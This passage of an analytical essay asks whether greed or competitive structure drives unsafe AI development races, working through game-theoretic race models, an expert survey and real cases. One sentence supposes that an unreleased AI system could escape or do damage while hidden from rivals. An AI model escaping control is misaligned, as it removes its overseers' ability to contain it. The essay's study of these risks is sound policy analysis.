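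A change of rules can remove the problem without making anyone kinder or wiser. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that lets only the tallest person able to carry out the project decide whether to do it. With five people, this would cut the chance of a mistake from 58 percent to 16 percent. They doubt that anybody would accept such a rule, and suggest a majority vote as one alternative.

The real cases that Bostrom and his co-authors describe are less clear-cut. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and, by their account, set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom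 and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. But he acted on a mistaken estimate and a fear of what others might do, and it would be strange to call him greedy.

Acting alone can also do great good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record may favour people who act alone. In their model, if the project's true value were +1, one person would wrongly reject it 16 percent of the time, while five people would almost never all reject it. Giving more people the power to act is therefore good when most available projects are good and the bad ones are easy to undo.

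The post accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution, but argues that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. This is a fair challenge, because although the model shows that good intentions are not enough, we cannot use it to estimate how many dangerous projects come from well-meaning people who miscalculated.

### When speed is worth more than safety

Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, begin with the usual reasons companies make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. These reasons are weaker for AI because customers can hardly judge how safe a model is, the developers may not know either, and much of the harm would be an externality, falling on people who never bought the product.

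If coming first pays better than coming second, every month a company spends on testing shrinks its lead. When one company moves money from testing to faster development, its competitors become more likely to lose, which gives them a reason to do the same. The companies may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous models.

Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues suggest that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If drug executives are about as greedy as AI executives, this comparison favours the structural explanation.

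The argument assumes that coming first brings a real advantage, and Askell and her co-authors admit that it may not. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. For most of the paper, they also assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but treat it as a worst case because they think other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development. That seems too generous to those other motives. A founder who expects his model to cure diseases has an unselfish reason to hurry, and he has another reason if he distrusts his competitors.

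Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation more likely, where cooperating means continuing to spend an acceptable amount on safety. Each factor corresponds to a quantity in the stag hunt.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | A company gains more when both cooperate | R rises |
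| Low exposure | A company loses less by cooperating alone | S rises |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by defecting on a cooperator | T falls |
| Shared downside | A company does worse when both defect | P falls |

Testing is a company's better choice when *p* is greater than (P − S) / (P − S + R − T), which is 2/3 with the original numbers. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in the direction shown lowers this threshold to 1/2. Customers could raise R by paying more for safe models, and a court could lower T by awarding damages against a careless company. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising trust alone would not be enough, because cutting has the higher payoff whatever the competitor does.

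Commercial pressure can also lead to what looks like a technical failure. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

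People usually divide the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives behind that last step.

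The Uber engineers seem to have been anxious about their jobs and their product, and nothing in the account suggests greed. But one crash can't show that other engineers would have done the same. We would need to know whether teams at other companies, under similar pressure, also switched off automatic braking.

### How seriously do experts take competition?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely.

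The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competition will cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7 percent.

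Competition seemed less pressing when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. It was not among the five most popular choices, which included weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and disinformation.

These figures are opinions, and the people most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. Participants rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The drop from 16.6 to 7 percent suggests that participants think governments and companies could make the race much safer even if nobody's character improves. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that the highest estimates had the most room to fall.

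The survey offers little evidence about greed, because its definition of competitive dynamics refers to developers or states seeking "strategic or economic advantage". That covers a government afraid of its enemies as well as a founder who wants to get richer. An expert who blamed greed for the race and one who blamed fear could have given the same rating.

### What if nobody wanted the prize?

Underinvestment and the disappearance of careful companies both normally require somebody to want something. If no company cared about coming first, a race would give none of them a reason to cut tests, and if no investor or customer preferred faster companies, careful ones would survive. But these wants can be ordinary, such as a company's wish to pay its staff or a customer's wish for a useful program. Greed would make the prize more attractive to greedy competitors and could make the race worse,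 but the race can happen without it.

Competition can create danger even without the prize. Askell and her co-authors note that a company might build a system it considers worse than no system if it expects a competitor's to be even worse. Suppose two laboratories both think it best if nobody builds a superhuman AI, and give that outcome a value of 0. Each gives a value of −1 to building one itself and −3 to the other laboratory building one. If both try, each has an even chance of being the one that succeeds, so the expected value for each is −2.

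A laboratory that expects the other to build will build too, because it prefers −2 to −3. This is another stag hunt, in which each laboratory will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. Otherwise they will race to build a machine that neither wants. A defender of the moral explanation could still say that each laboratory is arrogant to assume its own machine would be less harmful than the other's.

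### Capitalism or rivalry?

Critics who blame the structure of society often blame capitalism in particular. In the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely presented the conflict over AI as one between capitalism and humanity, with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other.

One reader replied that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and seemed no safer with dangerous technology than capitalist countries, as Chernobyl showed. The same reader added that the state's wish for security, control and growth drives much of China's AI industry. Alexander takes a similar view in a passage reproduced in the slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, where he calls capitalism "a big piece" of Moloch but says that it "doesn't quite fit".

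Lovely answered that the leading AI developers are still all corporations. A government has to think about stability and popular support, while a company can concentrate on profit, and he thinks governments are more likely to bear the cost of protecting the public. His critic agreed that capitalism probably makes AI advance faster, but doubted that this effect was large enough to make capitalism the main problem.

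Capitalism and rivalry partly explain different things. Capitalism may well explain why companies lead the field and why so much money reached them so quickly. It cannot explain why states without private companies also took great risks to keep up with their enemies, which rivalry explains better.

Neither private ownership nor commercial competition is the whole problem. Abolishing private AI companies would leave governments as afraid of each other as before. Merging all the companies into one would end the commercial race, but customers would have nowhere else to go, and the company would still have little financial reason to protect people who weren't its customers.

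## In models of an AI race, how much of the danger comes from motive?

A mathematical model of an AI race lets researchers test how motive and situation affect the danger, which they can't do by rerunning the real industry with kinder founders or half as many companies. Some of the model's quantities describe what the competitors want, such as how much they would mind losing, and others describe their situation, such as how many of them there are. Researchers can change one quantity, hold the rest fixed and recalculate the danger. The results are only as good as the model's assumptions, but they can show whether motive and situation each contribute a separate share of the danger or whether the effect of each depends on the other.

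### Enmity and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

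The number μ measures how much capability matters, relative to risk-taking, in deciding who wins. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety would rarely change the winner. When it is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking risks. Both μ and *n* describe the teams' situation rather than their motives.

The model represents motive as enmity, *e*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

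Suppose no team knows how capable it is, or how capable the others are. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s*. A rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team expects to gain ε*se*/μ.
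3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. It expects to lose ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and *s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety and the risk is 0. With μ = 1, the formula gives these risks:

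| | 2 teams | 4 teams | 8 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 0.25** | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| ***e* = 0.5** | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| ***e* = 1** | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 50 percent risk. Halving either their enmity or the number of teams eliminates that risk. Two teams with an enmity of 1 also face a 50 percent risk, so a race with fewer teams can be just as dangerous if their enmity is higher.

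Enmity and the number of teams multiply in the model, so the risk can't be divided into a share from each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its length. Both are necessary for the danger, because a team has no reason to cut its precautions if it has no rivals or feels no enmity toward them. The model therefore doesn't support calling either one the root cause.

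Enmity is not the same as greed. Someone who wants nothing for herself may still have high enmity if she dreads a rival's victory, perhaps because she expects the rival to use AI to rule the world. A greedy investor with equal shares in every team has an enmity of 0, since he makes the same money whoever wins. Enmity also depends on the market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for companies, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Coming first may not be much of an advantage, or the disaster may threaten the wider economy.

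Whether selfishness raises enmity depends on who would suffer from a disaster. Enmity is how much more someone values his own success than a rival's, divided by how much more he values his own success than a disaster. The selfish founder in the earlier calculation valued money and fame at 0.05 and his own death at −1. If a disaster would kill him and he values coming second at 0, his enmity is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. With μ = 1, even twenty teams led by founders like him would choose complete safety. But if the disaster would hurt only strangers, he would value it at 0 too, and his enmity would be 1, the highest the model allows.

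Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 face no risk if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If each team learns only its own capability, their formulas give a risk of 56 percent, because a team that finds out it is weak takes chances to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 percent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The teams' motives and number are the same in all three cases.

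Reducing enmity is also less effective when the teams know more. With two teams and public capabilities, an enmity of only 0.1 still leaves a risk of about 10 percent. Reducing the number of teams can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, more teams make the race safer because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

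The model leaves out honest mistakes. In it, any team can make its AI completely safe by slowing down enough, so every disaster results from a decision to hurry. Real developers may not know how to make a powerful AI safe at any speed. If so, neither better motives nor fewer rivals would remove all the risk.

### The most reckless competitor

Armstrong et al. give every team the same enmity, so their model cannot show what happens when one competitor is worse than the rest. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) lets the competitors differ.

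Each of his players develops its own version of a new technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful, but beyond a level nobody knows in advance, they cause a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, which more powerful versions are more likely to win.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing the contest is worth 0, and winning it is worth π, which can differ between players. A player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and causing the catastrophe. Polborn expects almost everyone to refuse such a bet, however large the prize, so π should normally be below 1.

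This π is the closest thing in the model to greed, but fear can also raise it. Polborn's first example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, which corresponds to a π of 0. A colleague who feared the Nazis more would have had a higher π without being greedier.

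The model represents the situation mainly through α, which measures how decisive the contest is. If one player's version is 10 percent more powerful than its only rival's, that player wins about 62 percent of the time when α is 5 and about 97 percent when α is 35.

Polborn shows that in equilibrium all the players choose the same restrictions, however much they differ in what they want. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player with tighter ones can loosen them to that level and improve its chances of winning without adding to the risk. The player with the highest π therefore sets the level for everyone.

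In Polborn's simplest case, risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. If three companies have α = 5, and two of them have a π of 0.1 while the third has a π of 1, the chance of a catastrophe is about 45 percent. It would fall to about 10 percent if the third company cared as little about winning as the other two, but it would stay at about 45 percent if the two careful companies became even more careful.

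This result supports the moral explanation, because changing one person's character can remove most of the danger. But raising the industry's general moral standards does not make it safer until the improvement reaches the worst competitor. Even that competitor is dangerous only because it has rivals. Without them, it would win whatever it did, so it would have no reason to take any risk.

Polborn also gives a condition that the common level of restrictions must satisfy. Call the following quantity the pressure on *N* players, where π belongs to the most reckless of them:

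pressure = ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × απ/(1 + π/*N*)

If the pressure is x, players will stop loosening only at a level where loosening by another 1 percent would reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least x percent. With two players, the pressure is απ/4 divided by (1 + π/2). The table shows the pressure for two values of π and two of α. The figures in brackets are the chance of a catastrophe in the straight-line case.

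| | α = 5 | α = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **π = 0.1** | 0.12 (11%) | 0.83 (45%) |
| **π = 1** | 0.83 (45%) | 5.83 (85%) |

A player who values the prize at 0.1 in a very decisive contest faces the same pressure as one who values it at 1 in a less decisive contest. An observer who saw only how reckless each player was could not tell which was greedier.

Motive is still necessary, because the pressure is 0 when π is 0. But for any π above 0, however small, all the players drop their restrictions entirely if decisiveness is high enough. In this model, an ordinary wish to win is enough for the worst outcome if a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

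These figures also assume some trust between the players. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, because a player who expects the others to do so gains nothing by holding back. Polborn assumes that players will settle on the safest equilibrium. If they instead expect each other to drop all restrictions, they can end up doing so even when α and π are both small, as suspicious companies do in the stag hunt.

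### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

In Polborn's model, adding competitors generally makes a catastrophe less likely, contrary to what people who blame competition usually assume. With π = 0.1 and α = 35, the chance of a catastrophe is 45 percent with two players and 24 percent with ten. As long as no player's π is above 1, the risk is highest with two players.

A small increase in power is less likely to decide a contest between ten players than one between two, so each player in the larger contest gains less by loosening its restrictions. Its potential loss hardly changes, because a catastrophe is just as fatal to a player with nine rivals as with one.

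Armstrong and his co-authors find the opposite, at least when nobody knows anyone's capability, because in their model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A reckless team is therefore harmed by its own recklessness only if it wins, and winning becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a reckless version of an AI can kill everyone even if its owner would have lost the contest.

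A year later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presented a model in which more competitors do make things worse. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, the industry's total resources stay the same but a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

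In the 2025 model, the only drawback of restrictions is that they make a version weaker. In the 2026 model, safety uses people and computers that could have made the firm faster, and firms compete to arrive first rather than to have the strongest product at the end. Neither result depends on the firms becoming greedier as their number grows. But an extra competitor can raise or lower the danger, so "competition" in general is also too vague an explanation. A structural explanation has to include what the competitors share, what they compete for and whose mistakes would hurt everybody.

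Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two laboratories in the earlier example did the same because each thought the other's machine would be worse, but a prize alone can have that effect. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 20, and if there is none, the first firm to build AGI gains 10. The first firm can then expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while every other firm can expect −0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm still tries to be first because it expects to lose less that way.

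Explaining the finding to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda said that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. This may be why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. Their warnings could be sincere, and their calls for regulation could be both sincere and self-interested, since a rule that slowed every firm would relieve each of the pressure to keep up.

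The firms in this example would still race if the catastrophe were worse. If each lost 2,000 in it instead of 20, coming first would be worth −794 and coming second −800, so first would still be better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about rivals in general: when a catastrophe would hit all of them, it cancels out of the decision to race, however large it is. Compassion cancels out in the same way, because a founder who grieved for every victim would grieve as much if a rival had caused their deaths.

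However, the cancelling works only if a firm's own haste doesn't add to the danger. In Armstrong's and Polborn's models it does, and competitors who are more afraid of a catastrophe are more careful. The prize also has to be worth something, because otherwise finishing first and finishing second would both be worth −8, and no firm would have a reason to hurry.

### Splitting up the reasons to hurry

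In the single-author working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (November 2026) tries to measure how much each reason for racing contributes. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he describes his inputs as illustrative.

The model covers the period from the arrival of an AI that can automate the engineering of other AI systems to the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI systems more capable. If all three devote half, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Going more slowly is safer in the model because it gives safety research more time.

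Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up from month to month. (A cumulative hazard of 12 percent means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) He defines a laboratory's hurdle as the amount of hazard a month of delay would have to remove before the laboratory would accept the delay. The hurdle has three parts.

1. **Discounting.** Income is worth less the later it arrives, by 0.25 percent a month. If a common rule made all the laboratories move together, this would be their only reason to hurry, and they would accept a month's delay that removed at least 0.25 percent of hazard.
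2. **The hazard externality.** A catastrophe would destroy all three laboratories' businesses, but each counts only the loss of its own. It ignores two thirds of the damage that its haste does to the group, so the month must remove three times as much hazard. This adds 0.5 percent.
3. **The contest.** A laboratory that arrives a month earlier has a better chance of winning the prize of market leadership. Gan's numbers make this worth 2.5 percent a month. Because the laboratory counts only a third of the damage, the contest adds three times that, or 7.5 percent.

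The hurdle in a race is therefore about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, so laboratories under a common rule would accept many delays that racing laboratories refuse. At their best common speed, the period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

To find out how much of this 69-point gap is due to the contest, Gan removes one force at a time.

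| Forces at work, besides discounting | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the last 27 points or so, about 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

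The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, as enmity and the number of teams do in Armstrong's model. The externality triples a laboratory's existing reason to hurry, so it does most harm when the contest is strong. The 65 percent figure is a reasonable way to divide the danger between the two, but no experiment could confirm it, and the claim that the contest explains over 90 percent of the danger is true only for one order.

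The contest explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes that racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 44 percent on average. Near 12 percent, its share falls to zero, because discounting and the externality are then enough to make laboratories race at full speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for a broader question than his. If the people who run the laboratories hold similar views about his scenario, they might race at full speed even without a prize for coming first.

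The estimate of the contest's strength is also somewhat circular. Gan does not observe how much a head start is worth. He assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the contest's strength to produce that result. The share of danger attributed to the contest would therefore include the effects of anything else that makes real laboratories hurry, such as curiosity, a founder's wish for fame or too low an estimate of the risk.

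Gan's method also cannot separate how much laboratories want the prize from how much speed helps them win it, because an assumed speed determines only the product of the two. He therefore has to choose the size of the prize, and he sets it at half of everything the laboratories have at stake. Reducing it to a quarter would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and so would halving the advantage of a head start while leaving the prize unchanged. As in Polborn's model, a greater desire for the prize has the same effect as a greater advantage from being ahead.

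In Gan's model, each new laboratory has its own computers instead of a share of a fixed pool. He too finds that more competitors raise the risk, which is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

### Is the externality what moralists mean by selfishness?

The externality part of Gan's hurdle covers only the harm a laboratory does to the other laboratories. A defender of the moral explanation might still claim it as evidence, because a company that ignores the harm it does to others sounds selfish. But few people would call a baker selfish for ignoring the profits of the bakery across the road. Otchere and other critics complain about disregard for the public, and Gan's calculation leaves out the public. Even his common rule is only what is best for the three laboratories together.

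One can add goodwill to the model to see what it would do. Suppose each laboratory values its rivals' interests at *w* times its own. It then counts more of the damage from a catastrophe, and it also gains less satisfaction from winning a prize that its rivals lose. With Gan's numbers, its hurdle in percent a month becomes

(0.75 + 7.5 × (1 − *w*)) / (1 + 2*w*)

This is the racing hurdle of 8.25 percent when *w* = 0, 2.25 percent when *w* = 0.5, and 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule, when *w* = 1. Even at *w* = 0.5, it is lower than if the externality alone disappeared. Goodwill therefore reduces the contest part as well as the externality, so the contest's large share of the gap does not show that motives are unimportant.

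Concern for the public could have the same effect, even if the laboratories had no goodwill towards each other. If each laboratory counted the harm to the public from a catastrophe as 32 times its own loss, its hurdle would fall from 8.25 percent to 0.25 percent, and it would again behave as the common rule requires. For a company with a trillion dollars at stake, that weighting means valuing each of eight billion lives at 4,000 dollars.

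That is probably the best argument for the moral explanation in any of these models. If the people in charge believed Gan's figures and still raced at full speed, they would have to care very little about everyone else. But they might not believe the figures, or they might expect the public to gain on balance, like the unselfish founder in the earlier calculation.

The calculation also requires all three laboratories to be equally conscientious. Gan considers a case in which one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two remain free to choose their own. The other two slow down in response, but only reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three.

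## Can self-interested developers hold back?

Two companies that compete this year will usually compete next year too, so each can respond to what the other did. If company A cuts its safety tests now, company B can cut its own from then on, so A has to weigh one very good year against many poor ones. This gives even a selfish company a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have if the dilemma arose only once.

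### Cooperation without kindness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither cares about the other or expects gratitude, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". But farmers have a harvest every year. If each helps only as long as the other has never refused, a farmer who refuses once loses his neighbour's help for good.

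Suppose the two AI companies do the same. Each tests fully until the other cuts its tests, and then cuts its own forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round's profits compared with this round's. δ is below 1 if the company is impatient, or if the competition might end before the next round.

1. If A keeps testing, it earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ).
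2. If A cuts now, it earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Testing is at least as good as cutting if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

The more a company could gain by cheating once, the more it has to care about the future to hold back. With the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75.

Both companies need only patience for this, not goodwill, and greedy people can be patient, because someone who can never have enough money also wants next year's money. Impatience often comes from the job rather than from greed, as it did for the lenders in Black's account whose pay depended on short-term profit. An executive who is 60 percent likely to leave before the next round, and cares only about what happens while he is there, has a δ of at most 0.4. He will cut the tests even if T is only 5.

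The threshold is higher if the companies doubt each other. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andres (2023) also considers a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time. With the original payoffs, this doubt raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The fear gap now matters as well as the temptation gap, because a company that tests may be the only one testing.

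Cooperation also breaks down if both companies know which round will be the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both will cut corners on safety. Since they know this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A company that expects its next model to settle the contest for good has the same incentive as a company in its last round.

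When the competition has no known end, patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to cut safety testing forever, both will. Under grim trigger, a strategy in which a company responds to a rival's first violation by never cooperating again, a single mistaken report that a rival has skipped its tests would have the same result.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

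The repeated dilemma leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add it and ask when firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The firms in their model care only about profit and no amount satisfies them, which makes them greedier than most real companies.

The model works as follows:

1. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
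2. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
3. There is no risk while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once it is ahead, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits forever.
4. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

Pacing means developing at speed *g*, so that capability stays level with safety. Whether the firms race or pace depends mainly on the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster once capability is ahead of safety.

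To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that racing raises a firm's profit by 40 percent a year, that a racing rival lowers it by 20 percent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the firms start level with each other and with safety, and that the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety they get.

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing |
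| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses 20 points of growth a year from its own progress but regains 10 because its rival has slowed too. Each firm's net loss is 10 points a year, so slowing together is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard above 10 percent. A firm that slows alone loses the full 20 points, so the hazard must be above 20 percent to justify it. Slowing alone also removes the risk only while the firm is ahead of its rival. In general, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a* and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b*, the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) for slowing together and (1 − *g*)*a* for slowing alone.

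At intermediate hazards, each firm wants to slow down if the other will. Grim trigger works here too, with both firms slowing down at first and both racing forever if either speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Some AI executives talk as if they were in this intermediate region. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reports that in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of AI companies say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but in the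 one-shot version, a company that knew its rivals would pause would gain by carrying on. A company that planned to carry on would also have a reason to say it would pause.

When the hazard is high, the firms can hold back to protect their own profits, without a law, a contract or any concern for anyone else. Selfishness is therefore not sufficient for catastrophe, even when selfish firms have all the money, talent and computers they need.

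The low-hazard result is much less comforting. The firms can pace and never have a disaster when the hazard is 25 percent a year, but at 9 percent they race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 59 percent. Both firms expect to earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they would refuse even an enforceable agreement to pace. Rivalry can't fully explain this gamble, because both rivals prefer it to the safe alternative. If the public would share in the disaster, critics have a good case for calling the gamble selfish.

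Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of society's losses. Counting them has roughly the same effect as raising the hazard. If each firm gave the public's loss as much weight as its own, it would treat a hazard of 6 percent as if it were 12, and pacing would become possible. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm that advances only as fast as safety research would give up less growth. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as a racing firm instead of half as fast, the cutoffs would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

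But restraint can come too late. When capability is already ahead of safety, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they don't grow but still run the risk. With a hazard of 15 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If catching up would take longer, they race, even under the strategy that would otherwise have led them to pace.

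### What rivals cannot see

A firm can punish its rival for speeding up only if it finds out that the rival has done so. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards because both then race at the same speed.

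The delay makes no difference at low hazards, where pacing is impossible, or at high ones, where pacing needs no threat. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same invented numbers, the formula allows a delay of about four years at a hazard of 15 percent, but only about eight months at 11 percent. When the firms only slightly prefer pacing, even a modest secret lead is enough to tempt them to stop pacing.

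In the model, a hidden capability is harmless until the firm releases it. If an unreleased AI system could escape or do damage, keeping it secret would also hide part of the danger.

Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay before rivals notice that a company has sped up. In September 2026, Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the access of employees. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. He welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the pledge. Even with good access, evaluators can shorten the delay only if rivals learn enough from them.

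A firm may also gain by making its restraint visible. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors in which, when a firm credibly commits to developing more slowly, its competitors slow down too. A selfish firm could make such a commitment purely to protect itself from its competitors' haste.

But more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm would prefer to stop second. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can expect its rival to follow in time. If news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that, as a result, when the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can first destroy the equilibrium in which both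 stop at once, and restore it only when news travels faster still.

### When the disaster would hit somebody else

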